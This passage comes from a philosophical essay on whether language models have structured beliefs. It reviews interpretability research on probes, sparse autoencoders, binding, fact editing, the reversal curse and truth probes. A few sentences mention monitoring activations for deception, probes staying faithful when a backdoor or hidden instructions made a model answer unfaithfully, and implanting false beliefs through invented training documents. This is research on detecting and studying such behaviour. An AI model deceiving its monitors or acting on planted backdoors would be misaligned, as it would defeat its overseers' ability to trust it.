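If *h* is (3, 4) and *w* is (1, 0), *h*′ is (0, 4).

Descriptions that label the same pictures also produce the same intervention. The three-sided polygons are exactly the three-angled ones, so both descriptions give the same averages and the same vector. The intervention's effects can still distinguish the two properties if the network has outputs that can differ. The polygon classifier has only one output for triangles, which will rise or fall whichever property the vector concerns, but a language model can answer separate questions about sides and angles.

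Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) combine these methods in *Stories in Space*. After each sentence of a story, they asked a language model to rate how happy the story was from 0 to 10, and did the same for sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. Linear probes predicted these averages from the activations the model produced while reading the story, before any question about emotions. Steering the activations towards happiness shifted the later ratings. Emotions with similar patterns of ratings also had similar activations, and the distances between emotions on the two measures had a correlation of 0.92.

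The results pass both tests, and Bigelow and colleagues describe the ratings as beliefs about concepts. But the labels for their probes are answers to a question containing the word "happy". If the model gave "cheerful" the same rating as "happy" after every sentence, a probe for cheerfulness would be identical to the probe for happiness. In practice the ratings would probably differ somewhat, and then the data would distinguish happiness from cheerfulness.

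Barez and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from either kind of intervention. Pushing along one direction can alter several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. When removing information has no effect, the network may still have been using it, because it may hold the same information elsewhere.

### What language models add

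A text can describe a simple polygon with three sides and four angles, even though nobody can draw one. A researcher could give a language model the sentences "The figure has three sides and four angles" and "The figure has four sides and three angles", along with two consistent descriptions. The labels "described as three-sided" and "described as three-angled" would then differ for half of the texts, and the two probes would no longer have the same loss.

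Separate questions also make the interventions more informative. Suppose the text mentions only that the figure has three sides. The researcher pushes the activations from "three sides" towards "four sides" and asks separately about sides and angles. If only the answer about sides changes, the direction evidently doesn't control both. If both answers change, the model may have one state for the two properties, or it may work out the number of angles from the number of sides. Pushing along the direction from the angles probe could decide between these explanations. If the model infers angles from sides, this push should change only its answer about angles.

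This pattern would match Mia's situation after her lesson, when she had stored the number of sides and inferred the number of angles. But it might show only that the network is sensitive to wording, which training to predict text would produce anyway. For example, a direction that separates the two descriptions might just encode that the word "three" came before "sides".

The researcher could test this suspicion by trying the same direction on "trilateral", on the French "trois côtés", or on instructions for a drawing program that never mention sides. If a probe trained on English sentences also worked on these, and if steering along its direction changed what the model drew, the state would not be tied to one word. That would be good evidence for a concept in the modest sense of a state that many expressions activate and that the model uses in many tasks.

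A defender of unstructured content can accept this evidence. Describing a figure as three-sided and describing it as three-angled are different facts about a text, and they are true in different sets of possible worlds. So if the model's states represent what the text contains, the states for the two descriptions have different contents, even if contents are sets of worlds. This is Stalnaker's reply about Mia's words, but it is much more plausible for a language model, whose first training task is about words.

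The reply is weaker if the states also guide how the system acts on objects. Suppose a language model controls a robot that has counted the sides of a frame, and changing the model's state for angles, but not its state for sides, changes how many corner braces the robot fetches. Also, no world contains a polygon that fits either of the two inconsistent descriptions, so if the model's states are about the figure, both descriptions have the empty set as their content. If the model reasoned differently from each, it would be making a distinction that sets of worlds can't capture.

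Text less convincingly separates the belief that Ann is Ben's parent from the belief that Ben is Ann's child. A researcher can write "Ann is Ben's parent, but Ben isn't Ann's child" and train a probe for each belief. But once a model connects the two wordings, it may use one state for both, and a second state would have nothing more about the family to represent. A difference between the probes would then be easier to explain by the wording than by two concepts.

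*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that directly relates a model's inner states to words. The lens measures how a small change to an activation would affect what the model writes, now or later. The researchers average this effect over a thousand prompts, because a single prompt would mix the state's general tendencies with the model's use of it at that moment. For any activation, the lens then gives a ranked list of the tokens (words or fragments of words) that the activation disposes the model to produce. The lens therefore comes close to measuring an inner disposition in the sense that matters for belief.

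The words in these lists are often absent from the text. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, "halfway" and "done" ranked high although they appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In other examples, the lens showed the model identifying a protein's function from its raw sequence and recognising a picture of a face. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with complex internal reasoning. The states seem to contribute to reasoning as well as speech, and they do not merely repeat the input.

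The lens still identifies each state by a word that the model might produce, and in its basic form it covers only concepts that a single token expresses. If "triangle" topped the list for a picture of Mia's figure, we could infer nothing about sides or angles. If "sides" ranked well above "angles", the model would be readier to talk about sides, but a defender of unstructured content could explain that in the same way as Mia's quick answer to the question about sides.

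### Black and white, or mine and theirs

The best-known experiments on what a network represents concern the board game Othello. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves that named the squares played but did not show the board.

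*Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that the model's activations nevertheless encoded the state of the board and that this encoding affected which moves it predicted. Nonlinear probes could label each square black, white or empty from the activations, but linear probes, which only multiply the activations by fixed numbers and add the results, did much worse. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes succeed if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. Adding vectors along the directions these probes found also gave accurate control of the model's behaviour.

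| Player to move | The disc is | Its colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | black |
| Black | theirs | white |
| White | mine | white |
| White | theirs | black |

The difference follows from the table. Write *s* = 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and *p* = 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. Suppose the activations contain *s* and *p* along separate directions. A linear probe for colour computes *w*₁*s* + *w*₂*p* + *b* and classifies the disc as black if the result is positive. Getting the first and last rows right requires *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* > 0 and −*w*₁ − *w*₂ + *b* > 0, so *b* must be positive. Similarly, the middle rows require *b* to be negative. No linear probe can therefore get all four rows right, but a nonlinear probe can multiply *s* by *p*, and the product is 1 exactly when the disc is black.

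Describing discs as black or white carries the same information as describing them as mine or theirs, once one knows whose turn it is. The move number is enough to tell whose turn it is as long as neither player has had to pass. Each description can also be defined from the other: a disc is black if it is mine on Black's turn or theirs on White's, and it is mine if it is black on Black's turn or white on White's. The same symmetry makes "grue" hard to dismiss on logical grounds, and here the more familiar colour terms were the less useful ones.

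The way the network works justifies preferring the labels "mine" and "theirs" to "black" and "white". Each layer begins by multiplying and adding, so it can directly use information from the previous layer that lies along a direction. One vector changes a disc from "mine" to "theirs" on every turn, whereas a vector that makes it black on one turn would make it white on the next. The new labels also suit the task, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of one's own discs and the opponent's.

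These reasons concern the form in which the network holds its information. At any given moment, "this disc is mine and Black is to move" and "this disc is black and Black is to move" exclude the same boards, so a defender of unstructured content can attribute a single content and treat the difference as one of format. A defender of structured content gets evidence for one set of constituents over another, but there are alternatives even to the description she prefers. The model predicts both players' moves, so "mine" can only mean "belonging to the player about to move". That description applies to the same discs as "belonging to the player who did not move last", except just after a player has had to pass.

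Smaller versions of the model show why the use test is needed. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a one-layer model made legal moves about 95% of the time, and larger models over 99% of the time. Probes on the first layer read the board about equally well in models with one, four and eight layers. But if a model uses its board representation, changing that representation should change its moves accordingly, and this happened in a four-layer model but not in the one-layer model.

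Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They matched the models' features to the board without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy, and found that the models had learned very similar features. This makes it unlikely that the representation of the board is an accident of one network. But structure alone can't identify individual squares. Turning the board through 180 degrees preserves both the rules and the opening position, so an interpretation that exchanges the square c4 with f5, and every other square with its opposite, fits every game equally well. This is a small, real case of the permutation argument. The connection between the network's states and the names of the squares in its input and output excludes the rotated interpretation.

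### Whether features come in units

A probe looks for a property the researcher has chosen. Researchers introduced sparse autoencoders to find features without choosing them first.

1. The researcher records a layer's activations over a large collection of text.
2. An encoder turns each activation *h* into a much longer list of numbers, *z*, most of which are zero.
3. A decoder has a "dictionary" with one direction for each place in the list. It multiplies each direction by the corresponding number and adds the results to reconstruct *h*.
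4. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the sizes of the numbers in *z*.
5. The researcher looks at the texts that most activate each direction and gives it a label, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge".

The penalty keeps the lists sparse, which usually makes the features easier to interpret. It can also merge properties that always occur together into one feature. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions of length 1 for three-sidedness and three-angledness, and every triangle activates each with strength 1. A dictionary with both directions reconstructs the activation with a penalty of (1 + 1)λ = 2λ. A dictionary with a single direction halfway between them reconstructs it equally well with strength √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. If all the training examples are polygons, training will favor the single feature, even if later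 layers use the two directions separately.

Autoencoders can also make distinctions that depend mainly on their size. Barez and colleagues describe feature splitting, in which one feature of a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. A feature for "bank" might become one for investment banks and another for river banks. In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. A feature that seems to stand for words starting with *s* may not respond to "short" because a separate feature for that word responds instead. Anyone who took the general feature to represent words starting with *s* would be wrong about "short", although the network may handle the word correctly.

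Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether dictionaries give a complete list of indivisible features. They showed that the dictionaries are incomplete by "stitching" together features from dictionaries of different sizes. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions that a first one had found. Many of these directions broke down into combinations of features from a smaller dictionary, so the larger dictionary's features are not all indivisible.

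Dictionaries of the same size can also contain different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. With 131,000 features on one part of the model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred from one run to another. Autoencoders with the penalty described above learned more consistent features across runs than a popular design that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features.

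Later work makes this instability look less damaging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that recur across runs contribute most to reconstructing activations and predicting text. The others have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface forms, but they are not just noise. In an artificial example where the true features were known, different runs found the same low-dimensional space, such as a plane, but chose different directions within it. Each run's features reflect both the space itself and a choice of how to describe it, just as a weight in kilograms reflects both the object and a choice of unit.

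The Jacobian lens doesn't provide a unique list of units either. A model's vocabulary contains more tokens than its activations have dimensions, so many different sums of the lens's directions can produce the same activation. Its designers limit how many directions may contribute at once, and call the choice of limit "somewhat arbitrary".

Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present an autoencoder's features as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a single true decomposition exists. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms and cells without asking which level is the real one. A decomposition that is good for controlling a network's output also may not be the best for explaining how the network generalises.

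This pluralism is sensible for choosing tools, but it creates a problem for structured content. If the constituents of a network's contents corresponded to its features, and the features depended on the researcher's purpose, then what the network represents would depend on that purpose too. A structured theorist can avoid this by tying constituents to facts that hold under every good decomposition. One such fact is whether some change to the activations alters a model's answers about sides, in many wordings and tasks, while leaving its answers about angles alone. Researchers may find the change with a probe, an autoencoder or the lens, but its effects do not depend on how they found it.

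## Attributing structured beliefs to language models

An experimenter who can change a model's answers about sides without changing its answers about angles has found a state that concerns sides, but not necessarily a belief. The state might be active because the model believes the figure has three sides, because it believes the figure doesn't, or because someone has just asked whether it does. Chalmers calls the project of finding out what a system believes and wants "propositional interpretability". Its long-term goal is a "thought log", a running list of the system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, then a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

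A list of active concepts can't replace such a log, as the example of "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans" showed. A list of propositions would not be enough either, because it would omit the important difference between believing that an earthquake has happened and having an earthquake as a goal.

Chalmers takes the format of the log entries from Lewis. Each entry gives an attitude, its degree, a time, and a sentence that expresses the proposition. Suppose a model with a camera examines Mia's figure. If contents are sets of worlds, "The figure has three sides" and "The figure has three angles" express the same proposition, so the log needs only one entry, with either sentence. If contents are structured, the two sentences express different propositions, and an entry could use the wrong one.

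Chalmers leaves open which view to adopt. He describes structured propositions as one standard view, but he also wants the log to cover states whose contents are not sentence-like, such as a mouse's map of a place. He suggests these contents might be specified as sets of possible worlds or as spatial structures. He also imagines logs that record the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it. A defender of unstructured content could enter a set of worlds as the content and use the record of the mechanism to note that the state depends on the figure's sides. A structured theorist would count that note as part of the content, but both would need evidence about the mechanism before recording anything.

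The evidence comes from a model's activations, which hold information it has extracted from the current text, and its weights, which hold what it learned in training. Chalmers compares the activations to a person's active judgements and the weights to the beliefs she keeps while asleep.

### Facts in the text a model is reading

Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. A model that merely registered the two people and the two countries couldn't say who lives where. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the activations contain "binding vectors", which work like matching tags:

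- activation for "Alice" = vector for Alice + name tag 0
- activation for "France" = vector for France + country tag 0
- activation for "Bob" = vector for Bob + name tag 1
- activation for "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + country tag 1

When someone asks about Alice, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches hers. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between tag 1 and tag 0 by averaging over many texts. They then added the difference to one country's activation and subtracted it from the other's. If the proposal is right, this should make the model put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, even though the vectors for the countries themselves are unchanged. The table shows how often the model LLaMA-30b still gave the answer that the original text required.

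| Change to the activations | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Switch the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Switch the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Switch both | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors of the same size left accuracy at 97% or higher, so the effect depends on the particular direction. The tags also work across subjects. In texts about three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones from a task about coloured shapes. The model then got 71% of the answers right, compared with 88% with tags from the original task and about 30% with no tags. The mechanism appeared in every sufficiently large model they tried from two families, although they also found a question-answering task that models solve differently.

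In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used binding to read whole propositions from a model's activations.

1. They trained four probes, for names, countries, occupations and foods. At each word, a probe reports one of its items or nothing.
2. They found a subspace, a limited set of directions in the activations, in which items that belong together are similar.
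3. For each country, occupation or food, the method picks the name whose activation is most similar in that subspace.
4. It writes down the resulting proposition, such as that Carol lives in Italy.

They trained the probes on simple sentences about two people and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They scored the results with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of propositions in both the probes' list and the true list by the number in either. If six propositions are true and the probes list six, five of them correct, the score is 5/7, or about 0.71. The probes scored within 10% of what the researchers got by asking the model directly. When hidden instructions, a backdoor or gender bias led the model to answer unfaithfully, the probes' propositions stayed closer to the text than its answers did.

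However, the method does not test for the relation of living in. Each kind of attribute is assigned one predicate, so if the probe pairs a name with a country, it outputs "lives in". The same pairing would support "Italy is Carol's home". Matching tags record that two things belong together but give the relation no direction. For Ann and Ben, the method would not show which is the parent, since both are names. Feng and colleagues leave such cases, in which items fill different roles in a relation, to later work.

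Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested directly whether roles can be read from the small part of a model's activations that the Jacobian lens can translate into words. Developers might monitor this part for signs of deception, and if they found "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive" there, they would also need to know who planned to deceive whom. Dawlah and colleagues gave three models sentences in which, for example, a doctor treated a nurse or a nurse treated a doctor, and trained linear probes to identify who did what. The probes were almost always right when they read the full activations. When they read only the part available to the lens, they did worse than on a random subspace of the same size. Removing that part damaged one model's grasp of roles but had no specific effect on the other two models' grasp of them.

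So models do represent who did what to whom, but a log made with the lens could leave it out. The design also bears on the parent/child example, because it included both active and passive sentences. "The doctor treated the nurse" is true in the same worlds as "The nurse was treated by the doctor". The probe had to give both the same label, and it succeeded with pairs of people it hadn't seen in training. The activations therefore contain a code for roles that different wordings share. A similar code would mark Ann as the parent whether the text was "Ann is Ben's parent" or "Ben is Ann's child". We would expect this if the two sentences have one content, though the model could also have another state that encodes the wording as well.

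### Does changing one part change every belief that contains it?

In Evans's imaginary language, a speaker who loses the state for one name loses every sentence that contains that name. With a language model, a researcher can change a constituent instead of waiting for one to be lost. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations for "France" with those for another country, the model's answer about Alice changed and its answer about Bob did not, which is correct because only the fact about Alice involved France. But each person in their texts had only one attribute, so no constituent occurred in two facts, and the experiment couldn't show whether changing a shared constituent would affect both facts that contained it.

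The texts with three facts about each person would allow a stricter test. If one state represents Carol in all three facts about her, switching the tags on the two names should swap the two people's countries, occupations and foods together. Switching the tags on the countries should swap only the countries. A text that mentions Carol twice is harder to test because the model has separate activations for each mention, and if only one is changed, the other may still determine the output. Evans's state for a name, by contrast, is active whenever the speaker hears the name.

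The later paper *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten tasks and found that the order in which pairs appear is a reliable guide for the model only near the beginning and end of a text. In the middle, models also rely on the identity of the item's partner and on a direct pointer to the item. This complicates the test, because a researcher who changed only one of these might wrongly conclude that the facts had no part in common.

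*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to Evans's picture. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, linear methods could recover two indices from the activations, one for the entity and one for the relation, much as a row and a column identify a cell in a grid. But Davies's speaker with 100 separately stored meanings also had a grid, so recovering the indices does not show that the facts in a row depend on a common state. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B on objects moved between boxes and found no consistent record of the whole arrangement in its activations at the last word, so if the model has anything like Lewis's map, it is spread across activations at different points in the text.

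### Facts stored in the weights

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon doubted that networks store beliefs separately. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), they argued that everyday psychology treats beliefs as discrete, so that a person can forget one thing and remember the rest. She may also have two beliefs that each give her a reason to go to the office, but go because of only one.

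Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained a small network to judge sixteen sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. They trained a second network on the same sentences and one more, "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed throughout, and no part of the second network corresponded to the extra fact. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs as we ordinarily conceive of them.

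Comparing weights is a poor way to find what two networks share, since networks with very different weights can perform the same task. The argument also isn't evidence against structured beliefs. Evans's compositional speaker doesn't have a separate state for each sentence either, only states for names and predicates. A network could likewise have states for concepts rather than for each belief.

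Kevin Meng and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), seemed to show that researchers could isolate single facts in a language model. They gave a model the start of a sentence saying where the Eiffel Tower is, disrupted the activations for the tower's name, and restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring activations in the middle layers did the most to bring back "Paris", apart from restoring those just before the answer. They then changed the weights in the middle layers so that the model answered "Rome". According to Chalmers, the edited model also gave related answers, such as advising visitors to the tower to fly to Rome.

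The editing method treats part of a layer as a table that turns a key *k*, produced by the subject's name, into a value *v* that carries information about the subject. If *W* is the matrix of weights and *v*\* the new value, a simplified form of the edit is

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*).

For the original key, *W*′*k* = *v*\*. For any key *q* perpendicular to *k*, the product *k*ᵀ*q* is 0, so *W*′*q* = *Wq*. If "Rome" produces a key roughly perpendicular to the Eiffel Tower's, the edit will hardly affect what the model says about Rome. Chalmers reports this kind of failure. The edited model doesn't name the Eiffel Tower when a prompt begins by saying that Rome has a tower, and models handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately.

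The formula would produce a one-directional change however the model had stored the original fact, so the change is not evidence that the model had stored only a link from one name to the other instead of a fact about the tower and the city. Later work also weakened the claim about location. Peter Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that the layers where restoration has the most effect are not reliably the best layers to edit.

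Researchers now also try to implant beliefs by training a model on many invented documents that present a false claim as true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that this works only sometimes, and fails more often when the claim is implausible. Checking whether it has worked raises the same problem as checking for a belief the model acquired in the usual way.

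### The reversal curse

Ordinary training produces one-directional effects too. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*. The name always came before the description in one group of facts and after it in another. Each fact appeared in thirty wordings. The researchers then gave the model a name and asked for the description, or gave it a description and asked for the name.

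| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50% correct | 0% correct |
| Description first | 97% correct | 0.1% correct |

When the question reversed the order, the model gave the right name no higher a probability than a random name. Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when they took the pairs it had got right and asked for the parent's child, it answered correctly only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son.

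The failure affects facts a model learned in training. If the prompt says who someone's mother is, the model can easily name the mother's son. The failure persisted in GPT-4o. Shen Nie and colleagues reported in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) that it could supply the next line of a famous Chinese poem about 83% of the time, but the previous line only about 34% of the time. Systems that reason at length or search the web are harder to test. Asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, such a system could list famous actors and recall each one's mother, and its correct answer would still depend on the same one-directional link from son to mother. Developers can also add reversed text to the training data, which removes the symptom for the facts it covers.

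The reversal curse arises partly because training adjusts a model to predict later words from earlier ones. Boshi Wang and Huan Sun, in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025), look for a deeper cause in the way models represent concepts. They argue that a model represents a person differently when reading about her than when predicting her as the answer, so what it learns about her in one role doesn't carry over to the other. They add that representations of different concepts are entangled, so learning about one disturbs others. They designed a model that predicts abstract representations instead of words, and it learned to reverse facts without reversed training data.

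If Wang and Sun are right, stored facts fail Evans's test, because no single state for Mary Lee Pfeiffer is involved in every stored fact about her. Stored facts would also lack one of the six properties by which Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum recognise a language of thought, namely that a constituent stays the same whatever role it fills.

When a prompt states that Pfeiffer is Cruise's parent, GPT-4 immediately infers that he is her child, and vice versa. It evidently has both relational concepts and has connected them, so it is hard to accept that it had a structured belief that Pfeiffer is Cruise's parent but lacked the belief that he is her child. The invented facts are even harder to reconcile with this reading. "Daphne Barrington is the director" and "The director is Daphne Barrington" have the same constituents, so the structured theorist would have to treat the order of the terms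 in an identity as part of what the model believes.

Fragmentation fits better, because on that view the information that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother is available when the question starts with him and unavailable when it starts with her. A theory on which beliefs answer questions gives a similar result, as it did for Ben's parents and Ann's children. A sharper experiment would ask a model both "Is Pfeiffer Cruise's parent?" and "Is Cruise Pfeiffer's child?" These are the same question on the second theory, so it couldn't explain a model that regularly said yes to one and no to the other, while an access table with a row for each wording could.

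GPT-3 learned more about the invented facts than a habit of following some words with others, because it could answer new prompts as long as they kept the order. But a sceptic who denies that the model has any belief here is right that we would be puzzled by a person who knew who Cruise's mother was but could not answer the reverse question at all. Chalmers likens models with unstable answers to people whom Schwitzgebel describes as in between believing something and not believing it. That description seems to fit stored facts that a model can use in only one direction. Information in the prompt is a better candidate for structured belief, because the model can use it in both directions and its parts can be changed separately.

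### Truth probes

Researchers have tried to find a general sign of what a model takes to be true, rather than looking for one fact at a time. A truth probe uses a model's activations for a statement to classify the statement as true or false. If a probe worked for every statement, it could fill in much of a thought log.

Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two methods for detecting a language model's beliefs, and *Still no lie detector for LLMs* presents the results to a wider audience. One method trains a probe on statements with known truth values. They found that probes trained on affirmative statements often did no better than chance on the same statements with "not" added, and sometimes did worse. The other method, from Collin Burns and colleagues, uses no labels. It looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, with one of the two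 close to 1. A direction that tracks truth would meet this condition, but so would one that tracks what most people would say, or what a certain textbook implies. Levinstein and Herrmann nevertheless reject arguments that language models can't have beliefs, and treat the question as largely empirical.

Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the trouble with negation in *Truth Is Universal* (2024). They found that truth affects activations along two directions. Let *τ* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Then, apart from a constant,

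activation ≈ *τg* + *τpd*,

where *g* is a general direction for truth and *d* a direction whose effect depends on whether the statement is negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't tell *g* from *d*, so it may learn their sum. Suppose the two are perpendicular, *g* has length 1 and *d* has length 2. Multiplying the activation by *g* + *d* gives *τ*(1 + 4) = 5*τ* for affirmative statements, which the probe gets right. For negated statements it gives *τ*(1 − 4) = −3*τ*, which has the wrong sign every time. Training on both kinds of statement isolates *g*, and Bürger and colleagues then classified simple statements with about 94% accuracy.

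A comment on *How well do truth probes generalise* reports that probes transfer better between subjects in larger versions of Llama 2, which is another sign of progress. But *World Properties without World Models* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about any claim that a probe has found an inner state. Static word embeddings give a word the same vector in every sentence, so they have no states that change as a text unfolds. They still pass the checks that researchers have used to show that a probe isn't just responding to vocabulary, such as using texts that never name the state.

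Even a perfect truth probe would not determine which of several candidate contents a model's belief has. If the model accepted both "The figure has three sides" and "The figure has three angles", the probe would classify them the same way. Different classifications could be informative, but their interpretation would depend on a prior decision about what to count as belief.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for treating an inner state as a belief. The judgments it encodes should be accurate where the model is in a position to know, and coherent with one another. The same kind of state should encode these judgments across different subjects, a condition they call uniformity. The model should also use the state in producing its output.

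Structure matters for coherence. By the usual standard, degrees of belief are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to "three sides" and 0.6 to "three angles", and assigns 0.1 and 0.4 to their negations. The probabilities of each statement and its negation sum to 1, as they should. But the laws of probability then require a probability of at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 that the figure has three sides and does not have three angles, which is impossible for a simple polygon.

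A defender of unstructured content who insists on coherence will say that the probe may have found two fragments, or something that isn't belief, but not a single unified state of belief. A structured theorist can say that it correctly measured two beliefs that the model hasn't connected. She can still apply a weaker standard that requires coherence between a statement and its negation, or between a conjunction and its parts, but allows ignorance of geometry. The choice of standard therefore partly decides the dispute. If someone first discards every state that treats equivalent sentences differently, they can't then cite the remaining states as evidence that contents are unstructured.

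A larger set of measurements would be more useful than one pair of numbers. If one change to the model closed the gap for every figure and wording, as Mia's lesson did for her, the two concepts would explain the gap well. If the numbers also changed with punctuation, they would be better evidence of instability than of two concepts. A persistent gap between "Ann is Ben's parent" and "Ben is Ann's child" would be stronger evidence against belief, since connecting those two sentences takes no geometry.

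### Attributing beliefs from behaviour

Some philosophers think that none of this inner evidence is needed to show that models have beliefs. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from the observation that models answer questions and give advice. They argue that a system that does this knows things, and that whatever knows something believes it. They deny that they must first give a theory of what belief requires or explain how a model computes. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, use interpretationism, the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best explain its behaviour.

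Smith and colleagues adopt a similar view for practical reasons, and accept that it may leave content indeterminate. Suppose someone who has forgotten her keycard says that she left it at home. She might believe that it is in the bedroom, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface, but Smith and colleagues doubt that there is always a fact about which of these propositions she believes. These propositions differ in truth conditions, and an interpreter will often have even less evidence for choosing between equivalent ones.

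Language models are also harder to interpret than animals. We can be fairly sure that a hungry dog wants food, so we can infer what it believes from its actions. Smith and colleagues note that we have no comparable knowledge of what, if anything, a language model wants. A chatbot's actions are nearly all utterances, so when it contradicts itself, an interpreter can't use its other behavior to work out which statement it believes. Its apparent beliefs also change easily with the prompt, sometimes because it treats a description as a role to play. Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other, so on his account, uncertainty about what a model wants makes every attribution of belief to it uncertain too.

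In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita objects that interpretationism attributes too much. It encourages us to describe a robot vacuum cleaner as wanting to clean the flat, and it suggests that a model's states are of the same kind as ours. Chalmers proposes "quasi-beliefs", which explain behaviour as beliefs do but need not involve a mind. DeVita finds this inadequate because it could miss states that have no counterpart in human psychology, and proposes describing models with possible worlds instead.

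In this proposal, as in Hoek's theory, a question divides the possible worlds into cells. The system combines these cells with its stored information and narrows them down. If it settles on one true answer, it is in what DeVita calls a K-state, which resembles knowledge. In a B-state, which resembles belief, it also gives each answer a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. In a D-state, it ranks the answers by how well they serve a goal.

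The proposal therefore fits the reversal curse but can't distinguish beliefs about sides from beliefs about angles. Structure easily returns, as in DeVita's own illustration, where the answers to a question about the colour of the sky include separate cells for "blue" and each of its synonyms, and a B-state can give them different degrees of certainty. But synonyms apply to the sky in exactly the same worlds, so these cells separate sentences rather than worlds. A log in this format would record the words a model is ready to use as well as the worlds it has ruled out.

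## Whether a network's mechanism has one correct description

Evidence from inside a network can settle which structured belief it has only if there is one correct description of what happens inside. Similarly, we can use Davies's mirror constraint to choose between theories of a speaker's competence only if the speaker has a single causal structure for them to mirror. Interpretability researchers have a precise definition of when an algorithm matches a network, called causal abstraction, and they have found that many algorithms can match the same network.

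### Matching an algorithm to a network

An algorithm, in this context, is a set of variables with rules for working out later ones from earlier ones. It is a causal abstraction of a network if some map pairs its variables with parts of the network's activations, so that changing a variable affects the algorithm's output just as changing the paired part affects the network's. The usual test swaps values between inputs:

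1. Researchers run the network on one input.
2. They run it on a second input and copy the part of the activations paired with one variable.
3. They put the copied part into the first run, leave the rest of that layer alone, and note the new output.
4. They make the same swap in the algorithm and check whether it gives the same output.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which the algorithm's output matches the network's. An algorithm that scores 100% predicts what the network would do if someone interfered with it, so the test concerns the network's inner dispositions as well as its outward ones.

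### One network and two algorithms

A stairway light with a switch at each end can be wired so that it is on when exactly one switch is up. This is the exclusive-or function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs, *x* and *y*, is 1. Several algorithms can compute it. A "not-both" algorithm computes whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if at least one is but not both. An "only-one" algorithm computes whether only *x* is 1 and whether only *y* is 1, and outputs 1 if either is true.

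Take a network with three units between its inputs and its output. Unit *h*₁ copies *x*, *h*₂ copies *y*, and *h*₃ is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The output is *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 2*h*₃, and anything above 0.5 counts as 1.

| *x*, *y* | *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ | At least one (*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃) | Both (*h*₃) | Only *x* (*h*₁ − *h*₃) | Only *y* (*h*₂ − *h*₃) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
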